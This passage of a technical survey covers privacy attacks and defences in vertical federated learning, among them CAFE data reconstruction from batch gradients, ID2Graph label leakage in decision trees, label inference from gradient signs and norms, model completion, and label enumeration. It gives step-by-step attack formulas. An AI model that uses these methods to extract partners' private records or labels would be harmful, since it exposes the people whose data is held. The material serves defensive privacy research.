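F_2 = ‖ Σ_n s[n] h_n v_nᵀ − ∂L/∂Θ_1 ‖²

The second theorem guarantees that this converges to the true inputs if the model stays fixed, the layer has more units than there are training records, and the vectors v_n are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

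If a network has only fully connected layers, h_n is the record itself and the attack is complete. This case matters for a clinic and a bank, whose data are tables of numbers. Image networks usually begin with other layers, so the attack needs one more step.

**Step 3** recovers the images. The server invents an image x̂_n and a label for every record and adjusts them to minimise

F_3 = α ‖ ∂L/∂Θ (real batch) − ∂L/∂Θ (invented batch) ‖² + β TV(x̂) + γ Σ_n s[n] ‖ h_n − h(x̂_n) ‖²

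where Θ stands for all the model's parameters. The α term matches gradients, as DLG does. The β term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so removes noise. It drops to zero below a threshold, to keep the images from blurring. The γ term makes each invented image produce the layer inputs from step 2.

### How much CAFE recovered

Jin, Chen and colleagues split images among four parties and used 800 images at a time, with batches of up to 100, the most their graphics cards could handle. They scored the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, where higher means closer to the original. These are the scores with batches of 40:

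| Attack | CIFAR-10 (photos) | MNIST (digits) | Linnaeus 5 (photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 31.83 | 43.15 | 33.22 |
| CAFE without the α term | 33.93 | 31.93 | 28.62 |
| CAFE without the β term | 18.25 | 31.98 | 23.22 |
| CAFE without the γ term | 12.51 | 6.34 | 12.37 |
| DLG | 9.29 | 7.96 | 7.14 |
| Best of four other attacks | 18.94 | 13.38 | 12.32 |

On CIFAR-10, 31.83 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3% of the brightness range, and DLG's 9.29 dB to about 34%. Without the γ term, CAFE did only slightly better than DLG on the photographs and worse on the digits, even though the server still knew which images were in each batch. The lists therefore help the server mainly by letting it separate the totals in steps 1 and 2.

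Jin, Chen and colleagues conclude that larger batches give no protection against this kind of attack, contrary to a common assumption. When they raised the batch size from 10 to 100, CAFE's score rose from 30.83 to 38.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 32.60 to 47.50 on MNIST, and stayed between 28 and 34 on Linnaeus 5.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because these tests gave every batch size the same number of training steps, so larger batches made more passes through the data. A supplementary test on Linnaeus 5 held the number of passes constant. After 350 passes, the score was 24.86 with batches of 10 and 18.90 with batches of 100. The number of passes the server needs also grows with batch size. To separate N contributions, it needs at least N different batches, and one pass with batches of size K contains only N/K, so it needs at least K passes. Larger batches therefore slow the attack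 but don't prevent it if the server can wait for enough passes.

### What CAFE needs

CAFE requires a server that sees the whole model and the gradients for all its parameters. It therefore applies to designs in which a server distributes the model and the parties upload parameter gradients to it. These designs expose more than the basic exchange between the clinic and the bank, in which the clinic never sees the bank's bottom model or the gradients for that model's parameters.

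The guarantees also need a fixed model. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 40, the faster version of CAFE took 7,300 steps to reach 27 dB, which is 365 passes through the 800 images with no change to the model. A server that kept the model fixed for that long would not really be following the training protocol, and the other parties could notice because they receive the model at every step.

Jin, Chen and colleagues therefore also ran the attack during real training. It worked well when the model changed slowly. On CIFAR-10 the score was 31.24 at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001, and 25.22 at 0.001. In one MNIST run where they tracked accuracy, the model classified 68% of test digits correctly after 20,000 steps, which is poor for this dataset. CAFE's score was 20.72, a typical pixel error of about 9%. So data can leak while a model learns, but this model was learning more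 slowly than most developers would accept. The attack also gets harder as a model improves, because the gradients shrink towards zero.

The requirement for more units than records looks like a strong limit. The experiments satisfied it, with 1,024 units and 800 records, but a training set of a million people would need a layer of more than a million units. The condition is sufficient for the proof, though, and the attack can work without it. Suppose the layer in the three-person example has a single unit, with v_n equal to 3, 2 and 1, and one unknown input per person. If the batch gradients for its weight are 16, 17 and 9, then

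3h_a + 2h_b = 16
3h_a + h_c = 17
2h_b + h_c = 9

and the same arithmetic gives h_a = 4, h_b = 2 and h_c = 5. Here there are three records and only one unit. For a large dataset, the harder requirement is enough different batches while the model stands nearly still.

Later work has qualified CAFE, which dates from 2021. Ye and colleagues list its dependence on the network's architecture and initial weights as a limitation. *UIFV* (2024) describes another attack, CPA, that statistically separates the records in a large batch. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents an attack on ordinary federated learning in which a malicious server manipulates the model's parameters to isolate each record. Given enough rounds, it recovers whole batches of any size. Both attacks support the view that large batches are a weak defence, and suggest that an attacker can sometimes separate a batch without knowing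 the list.

According to *CausShield* (2026), reconstruction attacks on vertical learning first queried the passive parties' bottom models. As systems restricted such queries, researchers turned to the embeddings that the parties upload. *BVFLMSP* (2026), which models patient survival, tests its defence against a CAFE-style attack, but its server receives only embeddings and has no access to the parties' parameters. Each embedding belongs to one record, so the attacker has no total to separate and needs the shared index only to identify whose record it is.

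### Fake gradients

Jin, Chen and colleagues propose a defence in which each party uploads an imitation of its gradient. The party generates 1,000 random vectors, sorts the entries of each by size, and finds the one closest to its own sorted gradient. If none is close enough, it generates more. It then rearranges the chosen vector's values to match the order of the true gradient's entries, so that the large values stay in the right places.

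With the model fixed, fake gradients lowered CAFE's score on CIFAR-10 from 28.68 to 7.67 dB, a rise in typical pixel error from about 4% to about 41%. They also reduced the loss more slowly in training. The loss started at 2.77 in both cases, and after 8,000 steps it was 0.46 with true gradients and 1.15 with fake ones, although Jin, Chen and colleagues report that training is just as effective with fake gradients.

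They also compared the method with differential privacy, whose strength depends on a parameter ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The model did not learn at any ε tested, from 10 down to 0.1. From 1,000 steps on, the losses were identical to two decimal places at every ε, so something other than the choice of ε was probably preventing the model from learning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well differential privacy can work.

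Fake gradients have no formal guarantee. They preserve the order of the values by design, so the server can see which parameters had the largest gradients. The tests used the standard form of CAFE, but an attacker that knew about the defence might be able to exploit that order.

### Record numbers in decision trees

Many companies prefer decision trees to neural networks for tabular data. A tree sorts records with a series of yes/no tests, such as whether monthly income is below 2,000. Records split at nodes and end at leaves, where the model makes its prediction. Common methods combine several trees. A random forest trains them independently, while XGBoost trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

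Vertical training of trees uses the shared index differently. To build a node, the clinic sends the bank the row numbers of the patients at that node. The bank tries tests on its own features and, for each test, adds up encrypted statistics about the labels of the patients on each side. The clinic decrypts these sums and picks the best test. If that test uses one of the bank's features, the bank reports which row numbers go left and which go right. The encryption hides each patient's label from the bank, but the bank must know which patients are at the node to add up the right statistics.

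These lists reveal something about the labels because training chooses tests that separate patients by label. Patients in the same leaf are therefore likely to have the same label. SecureBoost's designers had noticed this risk in their widely used system of this kind, but nobody had measured it well. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, cite a dozen protocols that reveal the row numbers and present an attack called ID2Graph.

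The attacker is a single honest-but-curious passive party. It knows how many classes there are but has no labelled examples. It first draws a graph with a point for every record, and links two records if they share a leaf. The strength of the link between records i and j is

A_ij = Σ_t η^(t−1) · [i and j share a leaf in tree t]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The sum covers only the leaves that the attacker can see, which are those its own features created. For random forests η is 1. For XGBoost it is 0.6, which gives later trees less weight because they carry less information about the labels. The attacker then uses a standard algorithm, the Louvain method, to find groups of closely linked records. Finally, it clusters the records by these groups and its own features together, into as many clusters as there are classes.

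Takahashi and colleagues tested the attack on nine datasets. The attacker had half the features, and each model had five trees with up to six levels of tests. They scored the clusters by V-measure, which is 1 if the clusters match the true classes exactly and 0 if they carry no information about them. Five of the nine results show the range:

| Dataset | Classes | Own features only | ID2Graph, random forest | ID2Graph, XGBoost |
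|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.554 | 0.751 | 0.736 |
| Phishing | 2 | 0.001 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Drive | 11 | 0.283 | 0.729 | 0.660 |
| Fashion images | 10 | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| Avila | 12 | 0.085 | 0.252 | 0.200 |

ID2Graph beat clustering on the attacker's own features for all nine datasets and both kinds of model. The gains were large for Drive and modest for the images, where half of each picture already reveals much about its class. A simpler attack assumes that any two records that share a node have the same label. It often put all the records in one cluster and scored zero. Deeper trees generally leaked more, until the leaves held too few records to show a pattern.

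The clusters are unlabeled, so the bank would learn which patients belong together but not which group fails to pay. It might guess from what it knows of their finances, and a few known cases would show which group it is. *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack that also groups records by the leaves they share, then uses known labels to infer the others in each group.

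### Defences for tree models

The most direct defence is to keep the bank away from revealing nodes. Takahashi and colleagues call their version ID-LMID. For each node that a passive party might see, the active party compares the mix of labels inside the node, p_in, and outside it, p_out, with the mix in the whole training set, p. It allows the node only if

max( Σ_c p_in(c) log(p_in(c)/p(c)), Σ_c p_out(c) log(p_out(c)/p(c)) ) ≤ ξ

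where c runs over the classes and ξ is a limit that the active party sets. Suppose 20% of all patients fail to pay, and the bank proposes a test that creates a small node where 90% do. With natural logarithms the left-hand side is about 1.15, so a limit of 0.5 blocks the test. If half the patients in the node failed to pay, the value would be about 0.22 and the clinic would allow it. When the best available test breaks the limit, the clinic continues that branch with its own features only.

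The limit guarantees that no single node reveals more than ξ of information about the label, but it doesn't bound what several nodes reveal together, and ID2Graph combines information from several nodes. The evidence that ID-LMID stops the attack is therefore experimental. ID-LMID gave the best balance of accuracy and protection in most of the tests. In random forests with ξ = 0.5, it also cut the number of encrypted messages to 36% of the usual figure, because the passive party took part in fewer nodes. The drawback is that the model uses less of the partner's data, and access to that data was the reason for the partnership.

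Other defences alter what the trees learn. SecureBoost has the active party build the first tree alone, so that later trees carry less information about the labels. This relies on a large training set and shallow trees. The active party can also train on labels with random errors, which gives each label a formal privacy guarantee but makes the model much less accurate, since a few wrong labels can dominate a small leaf. Grafting-LDP, also from Takahashi and colleagues, recovers some of the lost accuracy. After joint training on the noisy labels, the active party finds the branches spoiled by the errors and rebuilds them using its true labels and its own features. The passive party sees none of the repairs, so the guarantee still holds. The method suits random forests but not XGBoost, where repairing one tree would change what all the later trees have to correct.

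Parties can also hide the lists with cryptography. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, illustrates a secret-sharing design in which each node has a vector with an entry for every training record, 1 if the record reaches the node and 0 if not. If the parties keep these vectors only as random-looking shares, neither can tell which records reach which node. But they must then process every record at every node, even if only 20 of a million reach it. Takahashi and colleagues think cryptographic protection requires too much computation and communication for realistic use.

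### Which protocols can hide batch membership

In neural network training, it is easy to hide the batch from a server that only relays messages and combines results. In *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Qiu, Pan and colleagues (2023) have the active party encrypt each row number with a key it shares with the passive party holding that record. The server forwards the encrypted numbers but cannot read them, and each passive party can decrypt only the numbers of its own records. *Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (2023) hides the batch from the server with encrypted channels between the parties. In both designs the server receives the labels in readable form, on the grounds that it cannot connect them to anyone.

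This adds little overhead, but the encryption has to give a row a new code each time. If David's row always had the same code, the server could use that code to track the row and set up the same equations as before, even without his name.

The designs do not hide the batch from the active party, which chose it. In the system by Qiu and colleagues, random masks hide the passive parties' individual contributions, and the active party receives only the total gradient for each batch. They state that the masks prevent data reconstruction. This argument works for the server, but the active party has the batch list and the total gradients for the model's parameters, which are the main inputs to the CAFE attack. An attack would not be exact because the model changes at every step, but the masks alone do not rule it out.

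Hiding the batch from the parties that supply the data is harder. Liu, Zhang and Wang mix real records with dummies to hide which rows in a batch are real patients, but the bank still sees the row numbers. The basic difficulty, as Jin, Rachuri and colleagues explain, is that after alignment every party has its records in the same order, so telling the parties which rows to use also tells them who is in the batch.

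Keeping the batch lists secret also reduces the noise that differential privacy requires, because each step reveals less about David if nobody knows whether it used his record. With batches of 40 from 800 records, the chance that a given batch includes him is q = 0.05. By the standard formula, ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), a step with ε = 0.5 then has an effective ε of about 0.03. *Privacy-preserving Data Sharing on Vertically Partitioned Data* (2020) uses q in its privacy bound for a party that cannot see the batch lists, and replaces q with 1 for a party that can. The paper calls the second bound "highly pessimistic" because it treats each person as if they were in every batch. *PBM-VFL* (2025) notes that this reduction does not directly apply to vertical systems, since the parties and the server know which records each step uses.

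Jin, Rachuri and colleagues recover the saving with three servers run by separate organisations. Each party runs its bottom model once on all its records, splits the embeddings into random-looking shares, and sends one share to each server. The active party also splits the labels and shares them in the same way. Before every pass, the servers jointly shuffle the rows without learning the new order, then form batches. Neither the parties nor any one server can tell who is in a batch, as long as no two servers collude.

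The parties send their embeddings only once, so the bottom models have to stay frozen, and the clinic and the bank would need good ones before they started. The servers also have to train the top model on shares, and shuffling a large dataset before every pass can be slow. For such cases, Jin, Rachuri and colleagues offer a second protocol that keeps the rows in a fixed, known order and adds noise that is correlated from one step to the next. They report a comparable balance between privacy and accuracy, so differential privacy does not always require secret batches.

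If the parties keep training their bottom models, they learn which records are in each batch, because the bank, for example, can use a gradient only if it knows which of its records the gradient belongs to. In a third protocol, the servers send each party a noisy gradient for the whole batch, and the party estimates the individual gradients from it. The noise limits what the party can learn from the gradients, but the party still knows exactly who is in the batch. To hide that, the parties would also have to train their bottom models on secret shares, which Jin, Rachuri and colleagues reject as impractical because the overhead grows with the size of those models.

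## What a passive party can learn about labels when the top model is hidden

Suppose the clinic sorts its patients into three classes: those who pay on time, those who pay late and those who never pay. For one patient the model predicts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The patient in fact pays late, which is class 2. If the top model is a fixed softmax, the bank receives the gradient

(0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.2, −0.5, 0.3)

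For every record, only the entry for the true class is negative, because each entry is the predicted probability of a class, with 1 subtracted for the true class. The bank can therefore read the label from the signs without knowing anyone's label beforehand.

In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), Fu, Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on six datasets and inferred every training label correctly. The attack needs a fixed top model. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey, points out that it also works only during training, since the clinic sends no gradients afterwards. The bank can still use the labels it has inferred to train its own classifier for new patients.

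Gradient compression, in which the active party sends only the largest entries of the gradient, is one of the common defences that do little against sign reading. The entries of a softmax gradient add up to zero, so the one negative entry is as large in magnitude as all the others combined. Compression therefore tends to keep the entry that reveals the label. When Fu and colleagues kept a quarter of the entries on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes, the attack still inferred 92% of the labels. Combining noise with random selection of entries reduced that to 39%, with the joint model 82% accurate.

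### Two classes and a trainable top model

Now let the clinic predict only whether a patient will fail to pay, and let it train a top model that it keeps to itself. The bank sends an embedding z. The top model turns it into a score h(z), and the sigmoid turns the score into a probability p. By the chain rule, the returned gradient is

g = (p − y) ∇h(z)

The bank doesn't know the vector ∇h(z), which gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the embedding. But the label y enters the formula only through the factor p − y, a single number.

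For a patient with p = 0.05, the factor is 0.05 if the patient pays (y = 0) and −0.95 if the patient does not (y = 1). The second gradient is 19 times as long as the first and points the opposite way.

In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) built one attack that uses the gradient's length and another that uses its direction. The length attack ranks records by the length of their gradients. It works if ∇h(z) is about equally long in both classes and the model tends to give the correct label a lower probability for positives than for negatives. Li and colleagues argue that this difference is common because people with no interest in a product never buy it, while interested people buy it only some of the time.

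Positives can tend to have longer gradients than negatives even when positives aren't rare. In a small example from the same paper, half of all records are positive, and a tenth of the negatives look exactly like positives. The best possible model gives every record that looks positive a probability of 10/11. The factor then has size 1/11 for the positives and is zero for nine tenths of the negatives, so a random positive has a longer gradient than a random negative 90% of the time.

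The direction attack compares the gradients of two patients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If the two patients' ∇h vectors form an acute angle, the similarity is positive when their labels match and negative when they differ. Li and colleagues found acute angles throughout their experiments, which they attribute to activation functions such as ReLU, whose slope is never negative. The weights between layers can be negative, though, so acute angles are not guaranteed. To infer a patient's label, the bank counts how many of the other patients' gradients have positive similarity with that patient's gradient. If more than half do, the patient belongs to the larger class. The bank only has to know which class is larger, and it can safely guess that most patients pay.

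Li and colleagues measured both attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random positive above a random negative. Over the first 500 training steps on the Criteo advertising data, the length attack's AUC stayed above 0.9 and the direction attack's was 1. On a set of skin images in which a tenth of the lesions were cancers, both stayed close to 1 throughout training. The test gave the direction attack the gradient of one known positive record. They chose this stronger attacker so that a defence that stopped it would also stop the counting version.

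With more than two classes, the gradient is a sum of several unknown vectors, one for each class, and no longer lies along a single line. An attacker can still try to group gradients that point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found in a 2026 study that this gave very low accuracy, sometimes worse than guessing, even on handwritten digits with a single passive party. So when there are many classes, a hidden top model does help protect labels from an attacker who sees per-record gradients. For a yes-or-no question like the clinic's, it gives almost no protection unless the clinic also alters the gradients or hides them, for example by encrypting them and revealing only batch averages.

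### Noise shaped to the gradients

Adding random noise to each gradient is an inefficient way to hide the labels if the noise is equal in all directions. In the skin image model, an embedding has 1,600 entries, but the gradients of the two classes lie close to one line. Only 1/1,600 of the noise's variance falls along that line, and the rest does little to make the classes harder to tell apart. The direction attack's AUC stayed above 0.9 even when the total variance was more than 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient.

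Marvell, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, chooses the noise separately for positives and negatives so that the two sets of noisy gradients look as alike as possible. It measures the difference between the two sets by their KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If the divergences in the two directions add up to at most ε, with ε below 4, then for every possible way of scoring a gradient

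AUC ≤ 1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

With ε = 0.04, for example, no attack of this kind can score above 0.595. The parameter s limits the total noise in proportion to the squared distance between the average positive and negative gradients. Within that limit, the best noise has extra variance along the line between the two averages.

At s = 4, both attacks fell to about 0.5 on the skin images. More noise also slows learning and can leave the model worse. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by training more than 20 times per method on each dataset, and Marvell almost always lost less accuracy than evenly spread noise for the same protection. A simpler rule did about as well, and sometimes better. It adds noise along each gradient's line until all have the same expected length as the longest in the batch. For the patient with a factor of 0.05 in a batch whose longest gradient has a factor of 0.95,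 the noise is about 19 times as long as the gradient. This rule has no strength setting and no guarantee against other attacks.

Marvell's guarantee also has limits. Marvell computes the noise by approximating the gradients of each class with a normal distribution. More importantly, the bound applies to one gradient at one moment, but the bank can average David's noisy gradients over many passes. Li and colleagues list the use of old gradients as an open question.

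Even if the active party adds noise to the gradients, the bank can still try to infer labels from its own bottom model. The gradients must carry enough information to train that model, and the bank keeps it after training. Yu and colleagues describe an attack on the embeddings that still works when the active party uses Marvell.

### Completing the model with a few known labels

Fu and colleagues showed that a passive party can use its trained bottom model to infer labels. After training ends, the attacker adds a few layers with random weights on top of its bottom model. It then trains the combined model with a semi-supervised method, using a handful of records whose labels it knows along with its unlabelled records. The combined model can predict a label for anyone whose features the attacker has, whether or not that person was in the training set. The attacker follows the protocol throughout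 and never needs the real top model.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues cut each CIFAR-10 photo down the middle and gave the attacker one half. The joint model was trained on 50,000 photos and was 82.8% accurate on new ones. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a bottom model with random weights.

| Labels known to the attacker | Completed model, training photos | Completed model, new photos | Random bottom model, training photos |
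|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 63.9% | 32.9% |

With one known label per class, a passive party could infer about two thirds of the remaining labels. Fu and colleagues think such labels are easy to get, since a company could buy them from its own employees. For example, a bank could ask staff who are patients of the clinic for their labels, if it knows what the clinic is predicting.

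The last column probably makes joint training look more revealing than it is, because a network with random weights and 40 labels is a weak baseline. A bank could first learn from its own unlabelled data. *LEA* cites a clustering method that sorts CIFAR-10 photos with 79% accuracy without any labels, although it works on whole photos. The gap between the second and third columns is better evidence. With 40 known labels, the attack was 17 points more accurate on training photos than on new ones. The bottom model had evidently learned something about the labels of those particular photos, which could only have come from the active party.

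The attack did not always do better on training records than on new ones. On questions from Yahoo Answers, it was right 63.4% of the time for training records and 63.7% for new ones. On breast tissue images, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.76 for training records and 0.75 for new ones. In these cases the attacker gained a useful classifier but learned little that was specific to the people in the training set. This still harms the clinic, which wanted the bank's data and not a competitor, but the harm is different from exposing a patient's record.

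The attack gets harder when the attacker holds fewer of the useful features. On Criteo, an attacker with an eighth of the features could hardly infer anything.

### A manipulated local optimiser

An attacker can infer labels more accurately by making the joint model rely more on the attacker's own bottom model. If the bank's bottom model learns faster than the others, its embeddings become useful sooner, and the top model gives them more weight. The bank's bottom model then contributes more to the prediction and so encodes more information about the labels. Raising the learning rate alone doesn't work well, because the parameters overshoot and oscillate.

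Fu and colleagues therefore designed an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and compares the new average with the last step. The scaling factor is

r = 1 + γ (new average / last step)

and the next step is r times the last one. Their experiments used γ = 1. Suppose the last step was 0.10. If the new average is 0.08, r is 1.8 and the step grows to 0.18. If the new average is −0.08, the parameter has started to oscillate, r is 0.2 and the step shrinks to 0.02. The algorithm also sets upper and lower limits on r, which this example ignores.

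On CINIC-10, a larger set of photos, the optimiser raised the accuracy of model completion on training records from 72.1% to 78.2%. Gains on the other datasets ranged from half a point to five points. The joint model lost only 1.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its F1 score on the tissue images rose slightly, from 0.834 to 0.850, so a clinic that watches only for falling accuracy would not notice the attack.

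The attack also worked when Fu and colleagues split the tissue images among more parties, up to ten. The attacker's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with eight parties and dropped to 0.64 with ten. When the attacker secretly added two features that another party also held, the score rose to 0.76.

Fu and colleagues class this as an active attack because the attacker manipulates its own training. But it is a borderline case of dishonesty, because the bank still sends the embeddings its bottom model actually produces, and many protocols let each party choose its own learning rate. If a protocol does fix the optimiser, no other party can see whether the bank uses it.

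Standard defences failed against the manipulated version of the attack because both the attack and the joint model depend on how well the bottom model has learned. On CIFAR-10, the combination of noise and selection that had worked against sign reading reduced the attack's accuracy to about 25%, but it also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 40%. Rounding the gradients to a few fixed values weakened the attack by the same amount and lowered the joint model's accuracy by about 20 points. A small amount of noise made the attack stronger.

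### Attacks without labelled records

Several attacks use weaker information in place of known labels. The simplest attack groups the records and then assigns a label to each group. A well-trained bottom model tends to produce embeddings that are close together for records with the same label. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* describes work by Liu and Lyu that groups the embeddings with k-means, and work by Sun and colleagues that separates two classes by the main direction in which the embeddings vary. The attacker can then use the group sizes to assign the labels. If the bank finds a group of 900 patients and a group of 100, the smaller group is probably the one that fails to pay.

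An attacker can also build a substitute for the hidden top model. It starts with an invented model and an invented label for every record, then adjusts both until they reproduce the gradients it received. Many wrong combinations can also reproduce those gradients. ExPLoit, an attack by Kariyappa and Qureshi that the survey describes, narrows them down by requiring that the invented labels occur in the true proportions, that each label be close to a definite class, and that the invented model predict the labels well. The attacker has to know the true proportions, which may be public for a common disease or a typical rate of unpaid bills.

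### How much bottom models learn about labels

Clustering and model completion both rely on the bottom model having learned to separate the labels. Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that it mostly hasn't. In their account, bottom models extract features, and the top model does nearly all of the mapping from features to labels. They call the earlier successes largely an illusion, produced by datasets whose labels happen to match natural groups in the features.

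Their first evidence is a measurement of mutual information,

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | T) is what remains of it for someone who knows the layer's output T. They estimated this for every layer of five models, each trained on a different image dataset, with between 1 and 16 passive parties. The highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest in the bottom models. With more parties, each bottom model's final layer scored lower, and on three of the datasets the values jumped at the first layer of the top model. Liu and colleagues named this model compensation: the top model makes up for what the bottom models fail to learn about labels.

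Their proof that mutual information with the label rises with depth has a flaw. It treats the label as the end of a chain that starts with the features and passes through each layer, which describes the model's prediction rather than the true label. The true label exists before training starts, and a layer that sees only the bank's features cannot contain more information about it than those features do. From one layer of a bottom model to the next, that information can stay level or fall. It can rise only where the top model combines several parties' embeddings. The rise measured inside the bottom models therefore probably means that the label information becomes easier for the estimator to detect, not that there is more of it. An attacker with better tools might extract label information that the estimator missed.

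The second piece of evidence comes from task reassignment, an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer matched the natural groups. On MNIST, for example, they replaced the ten digits with two classes, odd and even. The joint model stayed as accurate as before. The reported accuracy of model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, and that of clustering from 85.5% to 17.0%.

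These figures exaggerate the change because Liu and colleagues rescaled them. Random guessing is right 10% of the time for ten digits and 50% for odd and even, so they divided the odd-and-even score by 50% and multiplied it by 10%, which gives a perfect attack a score of only 20%. Before rescaling, model completion was right about odd and even 93.3% of the time, and clustering 85.0%. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy each attack closes. Model completion closed 93% of the gap for ten digits and 87% for odd and even, while clustering closed 84% and 70%.

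On CIFAR-10, merging the ten classes into five pairs reduced the reported score of model completion from 29.6% to 23.5%. Converted in the same way, however, the attack's score improved from 22% to 34% of the distance. There is better evidence of a real failure on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Clustering scored 9.6% on the hardest of the new tasks, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing, but it had scored only 20.5% on the original task. The original-task scores in this experiment match, or nearly match, those that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for models with unusually shallow bottom parts, where the attacks were already weak.

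The experiments therefore support a more modest claim, that attacks on bottom models do better when the labels follow visible groups in the features. The usual image benchmarks are full of such groups, but labels such as unpaid medical bills may not follow them. Income and spending help predict whether a person will pay, but bank customers don't fall into two neat clusters of payers and non-payers the way photos fall into aeroplanes and frogs.

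### Moving the cut

If label information is easier to extract from later layers, the clinic can protect its labels by running more of those layers itself. This moves the cut between the bottom and top models closer to the input without changing the network as a whole. Liu and colleagues compared a cut at the second-to-last layer of the whole network with one at the fifth-to-last.

| Dataset | Clustering, late cut | Clustering, early cut | Model completion, late cut | Model completion, early cut |
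|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 (photos) | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

Every attack score fell, and the joint model's accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.5 percentage points. Few defences reduce accuracy so little. Only the clustering attack on CINIC-10 fell close to the level of guessing, although Liu and colleagues write that moving the cut by three layers reduces attacks to that level. An attacker with a few labels still inferred about two thirds of the house numbers and traffic signs. Moving the cut also strengthened five other defences they combined it with, including noise and gradient compression.

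Liu and colleagues describe the technique as free of overhead, which is true of the network as a whole, but the clinic has to run more layers. The bank's bottom model is shallower, so its embeddings stay closer to its raw data, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may make its features easier to infer. They recommend a compromise and leave the trade-off to later work. The two parties may well disagree about where to cut the network, since the position that best protects the clinic's labels gives the bank's customers the least privacy.

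### Label enumeration

*LEA*, short for label enumeration attack, needs neither labelled records nor a trained bottom model to find the classes. The bank proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts the patients into as many groups as there are classes, using only its own features.
2. It lists every way of assigning the labels to the groups. With n classes there are n! assignments.
3. For each assignment, it makes a copy of its bottom model with the original starting weights, adds an invented top model if the real one is trainable, and computes the gradient that the bottom model's parameters would get in the first round of training.
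4. It compares each of these gradients with the one from the real first round and keeps the assignment with the highest cosine similarity.
5. It trains that copy fully and uses it to predict labels.

The first round is informative because all the copies start from the same parameters. With two classes, an untrained model predicts roughly 0.5 for every sample, so its errors are about +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. Swapping the labels flips the signs of these errors, which reverses the gradient. On a breast cancer dataset with a trainable neural network, the right assignment had a similarity of 0.87 and the wrong one −0.70. Comparing the parameters of the trained models would have been far less reliable, with similarities of 0.75 for the right assignment and 0.69 for the wrong one.

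Ten classes can be assigned to ten groups in 3,628,800 ways, and trying them all would have taken about three years on an ordinary desktop computer. Binary-LEA, a faster version of this search, took 82 minutes on the same computer. It labels two groups at a time, trying 10 × 9 = 90 assignments for the first pair, 8 × 7 = 56 for the second and so on, 190 in all.

These are the results with one passive party and trainable neural networks:

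| Dataset | Classes | Joint model | Clustering | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| Loan applicants | 2 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, three digits | 3 | 96.0% | 93.0% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, five digits | 5 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, all digits | 10 | 94.7% | 88.7% | 82.8% |

The loan result is the closest to the clinic's task but the least convincing. *LEA* reports a class ratio of close to ten to one, so always guessing the more common label would be right about 91% of the time. The paper reports an improvement of 50% to 90% over earlier attacks, but it compares against model completion run without the labelled records that method needs.

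When the hidden top model is trainable, *LEA* also requires all of its starting weights, and all of those in the attacker's invented version, to be positive. This is a strong assumption because common methods draw starting weights evenly around zero, so about half are negative. With mixed signs, the attacker could no longer expect the right assignment to produce the most similar gradient. The clinic can therefore probably weaken the attack by starting its top model in the usual way.

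Noise helps less, since the attack kept its accuracy at a noise level that clearly damaged the joint model. This is probably because the attack uses a total over many records, in which independent noise partly cancels. The paper instead proposes a secret table that renumbers the classes. The clinic trains on the new numbers and translates the predictions back. The bank can still find out which group has which number, but not what the number means. The table does not reduce the joint model's accuracy, and on the breast cancer data it left the attack no better than guessing when the attacker had no labelled records. The defence fails if the bank knows the label of one patient from each group, or of just one patient in a two-class task. It also fails if one class is much larger than the other, as with the loans.

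### Whether the two 2026 results conflict

Liu and colleagues conclude that label inference is weaker than researchers had thought, while *LEA* concludes that it needs less information than they had thought. The findings are compatible because *LEA* assumes that the attacker's features fall into groups that match the labels, and Liu and colleagues expect attacks to succeed under those conditions. *LEA* calls this its most critical assumption. When its attacker held only one feature of the loan data, the clustering was 48.7% accurate and the attack 50.8%.

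Model compensation relies on what the bottom model has learned by the end of training, while *LEA* finds groups in the raw features and uses only the first gradient to assign labels to them. *LEA* could therefore work even if the bottom model never learned anything about the labels.

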